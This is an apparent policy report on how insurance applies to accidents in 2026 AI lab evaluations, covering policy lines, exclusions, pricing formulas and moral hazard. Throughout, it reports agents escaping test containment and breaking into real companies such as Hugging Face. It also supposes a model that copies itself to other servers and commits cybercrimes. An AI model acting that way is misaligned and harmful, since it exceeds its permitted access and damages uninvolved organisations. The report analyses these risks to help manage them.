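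Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers a company when its technology product or service fails and causes someone else purely financial loss, which is what most bystanders suffer. But it usually applies to mistakes in work for customers, and a lab that tests its own unreleased model in private has no customer. An outside evaluator such as Irregular is more likely to be covered, because building tests is the service it sells.

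E&O insurers have also been adding exclusions. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that some E&O policies excluded claims over decisions made "solely or materially" by algorithmic systems (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025). A policyholder would struggle to argue that this exclusion doesn't apply to an agent's decision to attack a real company.

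Timing can also cause trouble. Liability cover in both lines is normally claims-made, meaning that the policy in force when the claim arrives is the one that applies. The policyholder must report claims promptly and, when it buys or renews cover, disclose facts likely to lead to a claim. Anthropic found out in August about an intrusion from January. If a lab found a transcript of such an intrusion and renewed its policy without mentioning it, the insurer would have an easy ground for refusing to pay.

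### General liability and directors' cover

General liability is the standard policy for accidents that hurt people or damage their property. The usual American form excludes electronic data from its definition of tangible property, so an insurer could refuse most claims from the 2026 accidents without mentioning AI. The policy would be relevant if an agent caused physical damage, for example by switching off the cooling in a warehouse that stores medicines.

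Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance protects the people who run a company when someone accuses them of mismanaging it. Aon's *AI Risk 2026* lists inadequate model testing, weak oversight and misleading disclosures among the likely grounds for such claims. For example, shareholders might sue directors who let tests resume after several warnings. The insurer could pay for the directors' lawyers and a settlement with the shareholders, but it would pay nothing to the payroll company.

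Insurance is also of limited use in the two lawsuits against OpenAI. Liability policies pay damages, which LASST is not seeking, although an insurer might cover some of the legal fees. In the attorney general's case, California's Insurance Code forbids insurers to cover the penalties and restitution he seeks under the Unfair Competition Law, so OpenAI would have to pay them itself.

### Did anyone intend the harm?

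Liability policies generally exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, and California law forbids cover for a policyholder's wilful acts. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a goal. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script*, a law firm's note to insurers, stresses that they had not malfunctioned and had taken the most efficient route to their objective.

An agent is not a policyholder, though, and the exclusion depends on what the insured company and its people knew or wanted. An insurer could argue that OpenAI told a model to hack and switched off the safeguards, and the model then hacked. OpenAI would answer that it had told the model to hack a made-up target. Testing without safeguards may be careless or even reckless, but courts usually require more than recklessness to treat harm as intended.

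The hacking statutes may be the bystander's best way to recover a purely financial loss, but a judgment that someone at the lab acted knowingly or intentionally would give the lab's insurer a good reason not to pay. If LASST proves its allegation about what people at OpenAI knew, it will strengthen both its own case and the insurer's case for refusing to pay.

### Silent cover

Many of these disputes arise because insurers wrote the policies without considering AI. When a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, its cover for AI losses is called silent cover. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds it in policies for cyber, D&O, public liability and professional indemnity (the British counterpart of E&O). Fenwick, a law firm, finds it mostly in cyber and technology E&O policies.

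Insurers faced a similar problem in 2017, when the NotPetya malware led to claims on property policies whose drafters had not considered cyberattacks. The Lloyd's of London market responded by requiring property insurers to state explicitly whether they cover cyber losses.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-known estimate of the problem, that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agent risk was in silent cover as of March 2026. The paper takes this figure from an Aon fact sheet and gives no method for it. The figure could be a share of policies, policy limits or expected losses, and these shares might be very different.

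It is also hard to see how anyone could have measured this figure. Trout and colleagues themselves quote the view that many insurance managers "don't know how exposed they are" because they have no data. Aon sells advice on AI cover, and Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so both have a commercial interest in the gap. A gap is believable, since policies that expressly cover agents are new and small. But the figure is a guess at exposure across the economy, mostly from businesses that use agents, so we can learn little from it about labs' tests.

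In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a more transparent method, in which three people independently coded how 26 insurance products, older policy lines and exclusions treat 55 kinds of AI threat. They concluded that older policies tend not to mention AI where it is the instrument of a loss rather than its legal cause. They found it unclear whether giving a company's model hidden instructions counts as unauthorised access to the company's computers. Because they worked mainly from public materials, their findings reflect what insurers say they cover, and the contracts may differ.

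If a policy does not mention AI, the omission can favour the policyholder, because courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer. Labs are less likely to benefit from this, because they negotiate their policies through brokers and lawyers, and courts are less generous to a policyholder that helped write the disputed wording.

### What the new exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard forms that many US insurers use. Its AI exclusions for general liability took effect in January 2026, and *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (Lerner, 2026) lists three. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes libel) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.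 CG 35 08 applies to separate policies that cover harm from a company's products and finished work. All three are optional, so they affect a policyholder only if its insurer adds them.

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code. Trout and colleagues object that this groups agents with simpler programs that produce an answer and wait. Under this definition, the exclusion would almost certainly apply to a lab's agents.

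Yet the ISO forms would have made little difference after the 2026 accidents. General liability policies already excluded electronic data, and the forms' exclusions do not apply to cyber, E&O or D&O policies. A lab would mainly lose cover for physical injury and damage, the harms for which courts most readily award negligence damages.

Some insurers have gone much further. W. R. Berkley has drafted what the industry calls an absolute exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies. It excludes claims connected with almost any use, development or deployment of AI. Nearly all of a lab's work involves AI, so an E&O policy with that clause would be nearly worthless to it. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), an April talk to the Lloyd's market's wording specialists, also had an absolute exclusion on its agenda. A broad enough version in a cyber policy could remove cover even for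 a business attacked by someone else's AI agent.

It is unclear how many policies now contain these clauses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites reporting that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. CSIS describes insurers as retreating from AI, while Aon sees targeted adjustments and no broad withdrawal. Both could be right, because approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. A lab's broker would have to check whether the lab's own policy contains one.

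### How insurers responded to the accidents

Some cyber insurers had begun to limit AI losses before the accidents. In April, the British broker Assured (2026) discussed reports that QBE and Beazley were introducing sublimits, which are lower caps within a policy, for certain AI risks. These included regulatory fines linked to AI misuse and "LLMjacking", which Life Insurance International explains as criminals breaking into a company's language models to avoid usage charges. A cap on fines could affect a lab, but neither cap would reduce a bystander's cover for an ordinary break-in.

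In late August, after the accidents, Reuters reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing their cyber policies. In the story, carried by Claims Journal, Reuters found that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applied to AI and only occasionally considering exclusions. Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA expected insurers to keep reviewing policy wording as AI learned to carry out attacks on its own. Davis said QBE treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Beazley said it was developing new coverage as new risks emerged.

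Executives described two possible exclusions. One would address accumulation risk from widely used AI models and platforms. The other would apply when an agent acts as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers might classify as a non-cyber event. The second exclusion could lead to disputes after an evaluation accident. If a tester tells a model to break into a network and it breaks into the wrong one, the insurer could argue that the model acted as designed, and the lab could dispute that.

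Cover may also depend on human supervision. Philip James, a partner at Browne Jacobson, told Garlick that insurers would probably cover supervised AI but could have difficulty with fully autonomous agents, unless the agents had detailed instructions about what not to do. Evaluations would often count as unsupervised, because nobody watches many thousands of test runs as they happen, and OpenAI's staff let one run continue even after a monitoring alert.

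Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) reported on 18 September that Beazley had launched a "clarifying endorsement", an amendment to its existing cyber cover that expressly addresses AI-related events. Beazley presented it as reassurance about AI-related cyberattacks, so it will probably help bystanders more than labs.

### What cover the labs hold

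Labs do not publish their insurance policies. The only widely cited figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks with Aon's help. Another person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the real figure was much lower. The policy's terms are not public, so it is unclear whether it would cover an evaluation accident.

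If the higher figure is right and the policy applies, the insurance could cover the $100 million in computing capacity that Hugging Face wanted. But a policy's limit usually covers all claims in a policy year combined. OpenAI also faces copyright suits from the New York Times and a group of authors, and a suit from the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Other claimants could use up the money before a bystander is paid.

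Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported maximum insurance cover. CSIS says Anthropic is paying from its own balance sheet and is reportedly considering using investors' funds for future settlements. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had considered doing the same and had discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and funds to insure itself.

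Paying losses out of company or investor money is called self-insurance. A large lab could easily cover the payroll company's $10 million this way, and it would bear the whole cost if a court or settlement made it pay. But a lab in financial trouble may have spent the money or owe it to someone else, so bystanders might not be paid. A captive protects them only to the extent that the lab has funded it.

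When Rosanes wrote about the Hugging Face accident, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had disclosed an insurance claim. Hugging Face's insurer may have paid some of the company's costs, and OpenAI's may have paid nothing, but the public has no way to tell.

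## How do insurers price AI agent risk?

Insurers usually set prices using past claims. That would be hard for a lab's evaluation accidents, because AI agents have produced few claims so far, and next year's agents may behave quite differently from this year's.

### Pricing from past claims

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 delivery vans and pays 500 claims a year, averaging $8,000 each. The expected annual loss per van is the claim frequency (0.05) times the average severity ($8,000), or $400. The insurer might add $100 for expenses and $40 as a risk loading, which covers the cost of holding extra money against an unusually bad year. If it wants a tenth of the premium as profit, it divides the $540 total by 0.9 and charges $600.

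This works for vans because crashes are common, driving changes slowly, and most crashes are unrelated. Under a traditional actuarial rule, an insurer gives full weight to its own claim frequency only after about 1,082 claims, enough to put the estimate within 5% of the true figure 90% of the time. Even the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI described to investigators are far fewer than that, and nobody has published what they cost.

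In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li adds an actuary's complaint that agents leave sparse records of what they did and don't always respond the same way to the same situation. Labs have better records than most businesses because they keep transcripts of their test runs.

Agents also change quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks that agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length would double three times during a one-year policy, so by renewal the agents could be handling tasks eight times as long as those the insurer assessed.

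Past claims could lead an insurer to overestimate how often AI incidents will happen and underestimate how serious they will be. Between 2023 and 2025, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of AI use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. But the worst incidents became more serious, from a refund policy that an Air Canada chatbot invented to lawsuits over deaths. Trout and colleagues warn that these data are noisy and mix very different events. The incident rate may also not be falling for evaluations. AISI had accepted open internet access with weaker models, and its accident happened when stronger models misused that access.

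Insurers also face the risk that one defect leads to claims under thousands of policies, because three companies supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that selling more policies does not dilute this kind of risk.

For example, suppose each of 1,000 policyholders costs an insurer $10,000 in a normal year, but there is a 1% chance each year of a shared failure that costs $1 million per policyholder. A premium of $25,000 exceeds the average annual cost of $19,900 per policyholder. But in a year with a shared failure, the insurer collects $25 million and owes $1 billion. With 10,000 policyholders, it would collect $250 million and owe $10 billion.

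Frontier labs are especially hard to insure because there are only a handful of them, and four had accidents in exercises built by the same company. Trout and colleagues focus mostly on the businesses that build on the labs' models. There are enough of these businesses for an insurer to spread the risk.

### What insurers sell now

Some insurers now sell affirmative cover, which expressly names the AI losses it pays for. It comes as an addition to an existing policy or as a standalone policy. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on standalone policies at $50 million and describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

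Since 2018, Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold cover called aiSure, which pays when an AI system performs worse than its seller promised. In 2024, AXA XL added an extension to its cyber policies for businesses that build their own generative AI, covering problems such as tampered training data and infringement of usage rights. These are risks of building a model, whereas an evaluation accident comes from what the model does to people outside the lab.

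Armilla AI sells policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's market. Armilla and the insurer Chaucer launched a liability policy that covers claims arising from false outputs, declining performance and other departures from expected behaviour (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Financial Times' *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* gives the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. Before insuring a model, Armilla assesses how likely the model's performance is to decline, and Chaucer said it would turn away systems it thought too likely to break down.

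In January 2026 Armilla AI (2026) raised its limit to $25 million per organisation and extended its cover for autonomous agents. The following month Armilla and Chaucer began selling a cyber policy and an AI policy together, with rules agreed in advance for dividing a loss between the two policies, according to AgentInsured, a website about the market. Such rules could prevent disputes over which policy should pay. Testudo, another Lloyd's-backed firm, has a limit of $9.25 million, according to AgentInsured.

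The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a safety standard, AIUC-1, and audits against it. Auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously. In an interview for Goldman's (2025) *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares this approach to car insurance, where airbags and anti-lock brakes earn a better rate. Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and one of Anthropic's founders has invested in AIUC. Other labs might raise this connection if AIUC offered to insure them.

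The voice AI company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain a policy backed by AIUC-1. Its agents had to go through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, in categories that include privacy, security and reliability (Insurtech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). AIUC revises the standard every quarter, and certified companies must meet set scores in quarterly tests.

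Two newer entrants also focus on agents. Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses in November 2026. According to Bacudo's *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (2026), it covers the policyholder's own losses and claims by others, and its triggers include an agent exceeding its authority or acting without required approval. Cowbell's underwriters, who decide whether to insure an applicant and on what terms, look at how the business monitors its agents, how much authority it gives them and what controls govern their use. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, measures an agent's risk again whenever its model, tools or data change, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026).

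Sellers generally quote premiums privately, so outsiders can't compare them. They do not advertise cover for a lab's own pre-release evaluations. Most of these products are for businesses that sell or use finished agents, and AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. Applicants get good terms by showing that their safeguards work, but a lab testing raw capability has switched many of its safeguards off.

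An agent that attacked the wrong company would meet Cowbell's trigger, and a small outside evaluator might be the right size to buy the policy. But the liability claims in Bacudo's account are for discrimination, infringement, injury and property damage, and the attacked company's cost of investigating the break-in doesn't clearly fall under any of these. A large lab would probably have to negotiate its own policy, as OpenAI reportedly did with Aon's help.

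### A formula that uses test scores

Trout and colleagues propose a way to price agents without waiting for years of claims:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − margin)

Trout's employer, AIUC, would benefit if insurers adopted this approach, because AIUC-1 produces the test scores the approach needs. The paper discloses this conflict of interest when it compares AIUC-1 with rival standards. The paper's many other contributors include people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

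Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate it from their own records and from similar losses that involved no AI, since a company has to investigate stolen data whoever took it. Public incident databases rarely give dollar costs. To estimate the worst losses, Trout and colleagues suggest red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail badly. If an agent under heavy pressure will leak customer records but never moves money, the insurer can worry less about one kind of very large claim. Red teaming is less informative about losses from a lab's evaluations, because those depend on which real organisation the agent reaches. For example, one of Anthropic's victims happened to have the same name as a fictional target.

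Insurers use test scores instead of claims data to estimate the probability of a failure. For example, an auditor might give an agent 5,000 realistic tasks and find that it sends customer data to the wrong person in five of them. The insurer would then start from a 0.1% chance per task, whereas a motor insurer would start from past crashes. Unlike an industry average, this figure is specific to the current version of the agent, with its safeguards in place.

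But the simulated tasks must resemble the work the policy covers. OpenAI's models attacked systems outside the task less than one-hundredth as often with a commercial product's software and instructions as without them. An insurer that relied on tests of the product could therefore underestimate the risk of an evaluation by a factor of more than 100.

An underwriter could do better by estimating separately the chance that containment fails and the chance that the model then does harm. Anthropic's rebuilt task in effect measured the second chance, which was roughly 80% for Mythos 5 and 30% for two newer models. If containment failed in five of a lab's 100,000 runs, those rates would imply four accidents with Mythos 5 and one or two with the newer models. These rates are probably too high for ordinary tasks, because the rebuilt task had no permitted solution. Tests of the model also don't measure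 how often someone will leave a connection open.

Exposure is the amount of activity that could go wrong. Insurers often measure it by revenue or headcount, but Trout and colleagues prefer a direct measure of AI use, much as some motor insurers track the distance a customer drives. A lab could report its number of evaluation runs. But runs differ enormously, and some of OpenAI's agents ran for days. The hours agents spend with a possible route to the internet would be a better measure.

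The system specification factor adjusts the price for features such as the agent's permissions, its safeguards and the amount of human supervision. A factor of 0.8 cuts the premium by 20%. Insurers risk counting the same safeguard twice, because an agent with good filters should already have a lower failure rate in testing.

The sector factor makes an agent that gives financial advice more expensive to insure than one that manages a shop's stock. For a lab, the type of evaluation might be a better guide to risk than the industry, since a cybersecurity exercise gives an agent more reason to attack a computer than a mathematics test does.

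The accumulation loading covers the chance that one cause produces many claims. Trout and colleagues call this the most uncertain part of the price. They think the risk is low for now or that insurers can manage it with exclusions, and they recommend excluding losses that originate in a supplier's model. That exclusion could leave outside evaluators with a serious gap in coverage. If a lab's model recklessly attacked a real company during an exercise, the evaluator's insurer could attribute the loss to the model and refuse to pay.

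The last step divides by one minus the margin, as in the van example. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so the margin has to cover them as well as profit. It also leaves out the retention and the limit, which reduce what the insurer pays. Trout and colleagues present the formula as a schematic, and it would be hard to price a policy with it because errors in the inputs multiply. An insurer that set each of the six terms on the top line 50% too high would charge more than 11 times the right amount.

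### An illustrative premium

The following example applies the formula to a hypothetical lab that carries out 100,000 evaluation runs a year. No insurer has quoted the resulting price.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 100,000 runs a year | Assumed, but a real lab could count its runs |
| Probability | 3 accidents per 141,006 runs | Anthropic's July review |
| Severity | $2 million per accident | Guess |
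| System specification (controls) | 0.8 | Guess |
| Sector | 1 | Placeholder, meaning no adjustment |
| Accumulation loading | 1.5 | Guess |
| Margin | 20% | Assumed, but the insurer would choose it |

At Anthropic's rate, 100,000 runs would lead to about 2.13 accidents, costing $4.26 million. The control factor reduces this to $3.40 million, and the accumulation loading raises it to $5.11 million. Dividing by 0.8 gives a premium of about $6.4 million, or $64 per run.

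Probability is the only input that comes from a count of actual accidents, and that count depends on what the insurer treats as one accident. The figure of three counts each organisation that Anthropic's models broke into, but the break-ins happened in six runs. Counting runs instead would double the premium to $12.8 million, unless the insurer also halved the cost per accident. Adding the fourth incident, which came from outside the July search, would also require a new total for the number of runs.

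Runs also differ in risk. AISI reported accidents in ten of 122 runs. Applying that rate would give a premium of nearly $25 billion, which is absurd given that AISI found no harm from those accidents. A sensible insurer would price runs with open internet access separately.

The severity guess matters just as much. Xu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million, and using that figure would raise the premium to $15.6 million. If the typical bystander lost only $200,000, the premium would be about $640,000. The accumulation loading accounts for $2.1 million of the original $6.4 million, and hardly any evidence supports that loading.

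The calculation also assumes that the lab owes every dollar of the harm. If courts refused to award damages for purely financial loss and bystanders could recover only a quarter of their costs, a liability insurer would need to charge about $1.6 million. The premium would then reflect only what the lab's accidents were likely to cost it in court, and bystanders would still bear most of the harm.

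### Pricing from what an agent did

Xu and colleagues propose setting a price for each combination of customer, task and trace, the step-by-step record of what an agent did. An average rate charges the same for a run in which the agent only reads files as for one in which it deletes a database. The price also depends on the customer and task because an action that is harmless in a test database could be ruinous at a bank.

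Their software scores each action on five properties: how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened, and how clearly the record would show that the agent caused a loss. The score is the first property multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four, so reading a file, which leaves nothing to undo, scores zero. The score for the whole trace, *R*, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the riskiest fifth of actions. By default, the probability of failure is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6*R*)), which is about 5% when *R* is 0 and 50% when *R* is 0.5.

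The insurer then uses the customer's assets to estimate the size of the loss, allowing for the policy's retention and limit. The premium is the expected loss plus 5%, with an added charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

In one worked case, an agent repairs some code and then changes a company's live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the code edit scores 0.081 and the database change scores 0.621. Xu and colleagues calculate an *R* of 0.290 and a 22% probability of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324. That is 42% of the amount at stake, which no customer would pay to insure a single task. More usefully, the score passes a 15% threshold just before the database change, so the system could stop the agent and ask a person to check.

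However, the calculation in this case uses only the riskiest of the ten actions, while the method's definition requires averaging the riskiest fifth, which is two actions. Averaging those two lowers the final probability to about 13%, below the threshold.

Xu and colleagues first tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. Charging every customer of a product the same price missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, and pricing from traces reduced the error to $569. But the simulation generated the trace scores by adding a little random noise to each task's true probability of failure, so the scores were bound to be informative. Real traces might be much less informative.

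The test also used 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of programming tasks for AI agents. The actions were real, but the same rules that scored the traces also assigned hypothetical dollar losses, so accurate prices in this test mostly show that the rules are self-consistent. A human expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable, but the expert was checking pre-filled labels and had no actual claims to compare them with.

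A more independent test used 5,000 traces to check whether the scores could identify programming tasks that the agent had failed. It measured AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. The raw trace score reached 0.548, the trace model 0.637, and a less transparent neural network 0.676. Xu and colleagues attribute the trace model's result to a simple calibration with two numbers, but such a calibration can't improve a ranking, so something else in the model must explain the gain. Failing a programming task is also a poor proxy for harming a third party.

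The method looks more promising for preventing losses than for pricing them. On the SWE-smith traces, reviewing the riskiest 18.8% of tasks cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved about the same reduction but flagged 51.3% of tasks for review. These figures depend on assumptions about how much loss a review prevents, but they suggest that a lab could catch many dangerous runs by closely watching a small share of all its runs.

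Even with better information, the simulated insurer's premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of simulations when it added a modest charge for the worst cases. A much larger charge raised that share to 79.8% but drove customers away. The simulated insurer had no capital or reinsurance. A real insurer would have both and would survive more often, but it would have to charge customers for them.

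Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and bounded permissions, and say it is unsuitable for open-ended exploration. Their mathematical guarantee requires more past traces as the number of relevant features grows. It also requires about 16 times as many traces if the largest possible loss doubles and everything else stays the same.

Evaluations meet half of this condition, because labs run the same exercises thousands of times and so have plenty of comparable traces. But an agent's permissions are bounded only while containment holds, and a hacking exercise requires the agent to take dangerous actions. Breaking into a fictional company and breaking into a real one can produce nearly identical traces, and Anthropic's models often failed to tell the two apart. An insurer would also need a record of which addresses the agent was allowed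 to contact and which it reached.

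## Does insurance make a lab more careful or less?

Once an insurer has agreed to pay for a lab's accidents, the lab gains less by preventing them, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to counter this, because every accident they prevent after selling a policy saves them money. Insurance makes a lab more careful only if the insurer's pressure outweighs the moral hazard.

In the payroll company example, insurance can change whether a lab isolates its test. Isolation costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a $10 million loss by four percentage points, which saves a fully liable, uninsured lab $400,000 on average. Under the policy with a $1 million retention and a $5 million limit, the lab pays half of the loss, so isolation saves it $200,000 on average, exactly what isolation costs. If the limit were $6 million, the lab would pay $4 million of the loss, and isolation would cost more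 than it saved the lab on average.

That calculation assumes the premium stays the same whatever the lab does. But the insurer's expected payout also falls by $200,000 when the lab isolates the test. If the insurer passes half of that on as a lower premium, the lab gains $300,000 in total and again has a clear reason to spend $200,000 on isolation.

### What an insurer can do about moral hazard

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out a general framework in which insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure for safety outweighs the moral hazard that the cover creates. If a lab already paid for all the harm it caused and judged the risks sensibly, insurance could not improve its decisions. Trout therefore asks first why labs take too little care, and then whether insurers have the means and the motive to correct it. He did the research before he joined AIUC.

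He finds several causes. Labs are racing for market share. A lab that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its competitors, and a lab that causes a disaster damages the reputation of the whole industry. Some labs may expect the government to rescue them. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

Insurers have five main tools for changing a lab's behaviour. Retentions make the lab pay part of every loss, and risk-based premiums are lower for careful labs. Inspections let the insurer check whether a lab is careful. For example, the pool that insures American nuclear plants sends inspectors to each site and can add a surcharge for what they find. Conditions of cover make payment depend on stated precautions, such as checking every test machine's internet connection before a run. The insurer can also refuse to cover the lab at all.

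Trout says that the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers make good regulators, see a retention as simply the absence of insurance. On their view, the lab is careful about the first $1 million of a loss because nobody has insured it. Trout replies that even small retentions can change behaviour a good deal. That may be true of a small evaluator, but a $1 million retention would hardly affect a large lab's finances.

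Conditions of cover encourage care before a test, but they can also leave a harmed bystander without compensation. If the insurer refuses to pay because the policyholder broke a condition, a rich lab can compensate the payroll company itself, but a small evaluator may not have the money.

### When the loss is larger than the company

Some companies take too little care even without insurance, because they could never pay for the worst harm they might cause. Such companies are called judgment-proof, and damages beyond what they can pay do not deter them.

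Suppose a lab with $5 billion in assets runs a test that has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss. Spending $40 million on precautions would cut the chance to 0.4%. The expected loss would fall by 0.6% of $10 billion, or $60 million, so society is better off if the lab takes them. But the lab can lose no more than its $5 billion, so its own expected saving is only $30 million. It declines the precautions because they cost more than that.

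Full insurance can correct this if the premium depends on care. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, the lab would pay $100 million for cover if it skipped the precautions and $40 million if it took them. Taking them saves $60 million on the premium, so the lab spends the $40 million they cost. An insurer that charges $100 million either way removes that incentive.

| The lab's position | Expected cost without precautions | Expected cost with precautions | Decision |
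|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, can pay $10 billion | $100 million | $80 million | Buys them |
| No insurance, has $5 billion | $50 million | $60 million | Declines |
| Full insurance, premium depends on care | $100 million | $80 million | Buys them |
| Full insurance, flat premium | $100 million | $140 million | Declines |

The lab with $5 billion would not choose either policy, because going without insurance or precautions costs it $50 million on average and the cheapest insured option costs $80 million. The extra $30 million would mostly protect other people, which is why Trout wants governments to make cover for catastrophic losses compulsory. With a flat premium, a retention couldn't make the precautions pay for themselves either, because it would have to exceed $6.7 billion, more than the lab has.

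Bankruptcy also has an effect in the opposite direction. If a company goes bankrupt after an accident, the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to its victims, so safety effectively costs the company slightly less than the amount it spends. Trout, following the economist Steven Shavell, points out that this effect matters less when the accident is less likely. In the example, it is worth about $160,000 to the lab.

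The distortion also grows with the size of the disaster, because the lab loses $5 billion whether its agent does $10 billion of damage or $100 billion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm.

### Rich labs and small evaluators

Accidents like those of 2026 would not bankrupt the largest labs. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Trout's assessment of the industry a year earlier used a figure of about $60 billion for Anthropic. He thought a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt AI start-ups, although Anthropic might escape by raising more money. That liability would now be a little over 1% of the company's market value. Market value is not cash, and a disaster on that scale would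 probably reduce it. But a $10 million claim from the payroll company would not threaten Anthropic.

A small outside evaluator with only $1 million, by contrast, has no financial reason to pay $200,000 for isolation that saves it 4% of $1 million, or $40,000. An insurer could give it one by charging less for isolated tests. The insurer would also have power over the evaluator, which might lose its clients if it lost its cover.

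But inattention is a better explanation for most of the 2026 accidents than a lack of money for expensive precautions. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet might take an engineer an hour, and even an evaluator with $1 million would gain by doing it. An insurer's application form could help. Someone would have had to confirm in writing that the machines had no live connection and that the fictional target's name did not belong to a real company.

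Insurers have less power over a rich lab, which can pay its own losses or set up a captive, an insurer that it owns. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that captives are too dependent on their parent companies to be a real check on them. But people in the industry told him that insurers take particular care over policies with limits above roughly $100 million. OpenAI's policy might get that care, if its limit is really as high as $300 million.

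Trout expects insurance to help most with rare disasters that cost outsiders more than $100 million. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The 2026 accidents were similar in kind, but nobody has shown that any of them cost $100 million. He expects insurance to help far less with small, frequent accidents. In the pollution studies he reviews, insurance seems to have reduced large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but it had little benefit for small, frequent pollution and may sometimes have made it worse. By Trout's reasoning, ordinary evaluation accidents are therefore poor candidates for insurance.

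### Harm that never becomes a claim

A rich lab can still avoid paying for an accident if nobody notices the harm or nobody sues. At least two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, and neither of the main lawsuits against OpenAI seeks compensation for a bystander.

Liability insurance does not close this gap, because premiums follow expected claims. Suppose only one in five harms leads to a paid claim. Isolation then reduces expected claims by one-fifth of 4% of $10 million, or $80,000. An uninsured lab would not spend $200,000 to save $80,000, and neither would a lab with a perfectly priced policy, whose premium would fall by the same $80,000. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) wrote in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* that insurance "likely will not work without liability".

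An insurer might even prefer that some accidents stay hidden. Suppose better monitoring uncovers ten intrusions that the victims would never have noticed. The victims can change their passwords and look for missing data, but the insurer faces ten new possible claims.

The insurer's interest changes when the victim is likely to notice anyway, as Hugging Face did. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) describes an attack on a manufacturer with 2,000 employees. The company pays about €20,000 for investigation and repairs if it stops the intruder early, but loses about €20 million if the intruder takes over and locks the whole network. These outcomes are illustrations, and most real cases presumably fall between them, but an insurer expecting a claim would want the lab to act on its first alert.

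Some precautions also protect people who would never sue. Closing an internet connection prevents intrusions that would lead to a lawsuit as well as those that nobody would discover. The insurer will ask the lab to check that the connection is closed whenever the check costs less than the claims it prevents, and an hour-long check easily meets that condition. Insurance is therefore more likely to make labs take cheap, obvious precautions than to make them pay for costly isolation or delay a test by a month.

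### The case for insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers could encourage safe behaviour better than governments, because they are better at gathering the information that safety standards require. Insurers also lose their own money when they misjudge a risk, whereas government regulators "are not paid for performance", as a shorter version of the article, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, puts it.

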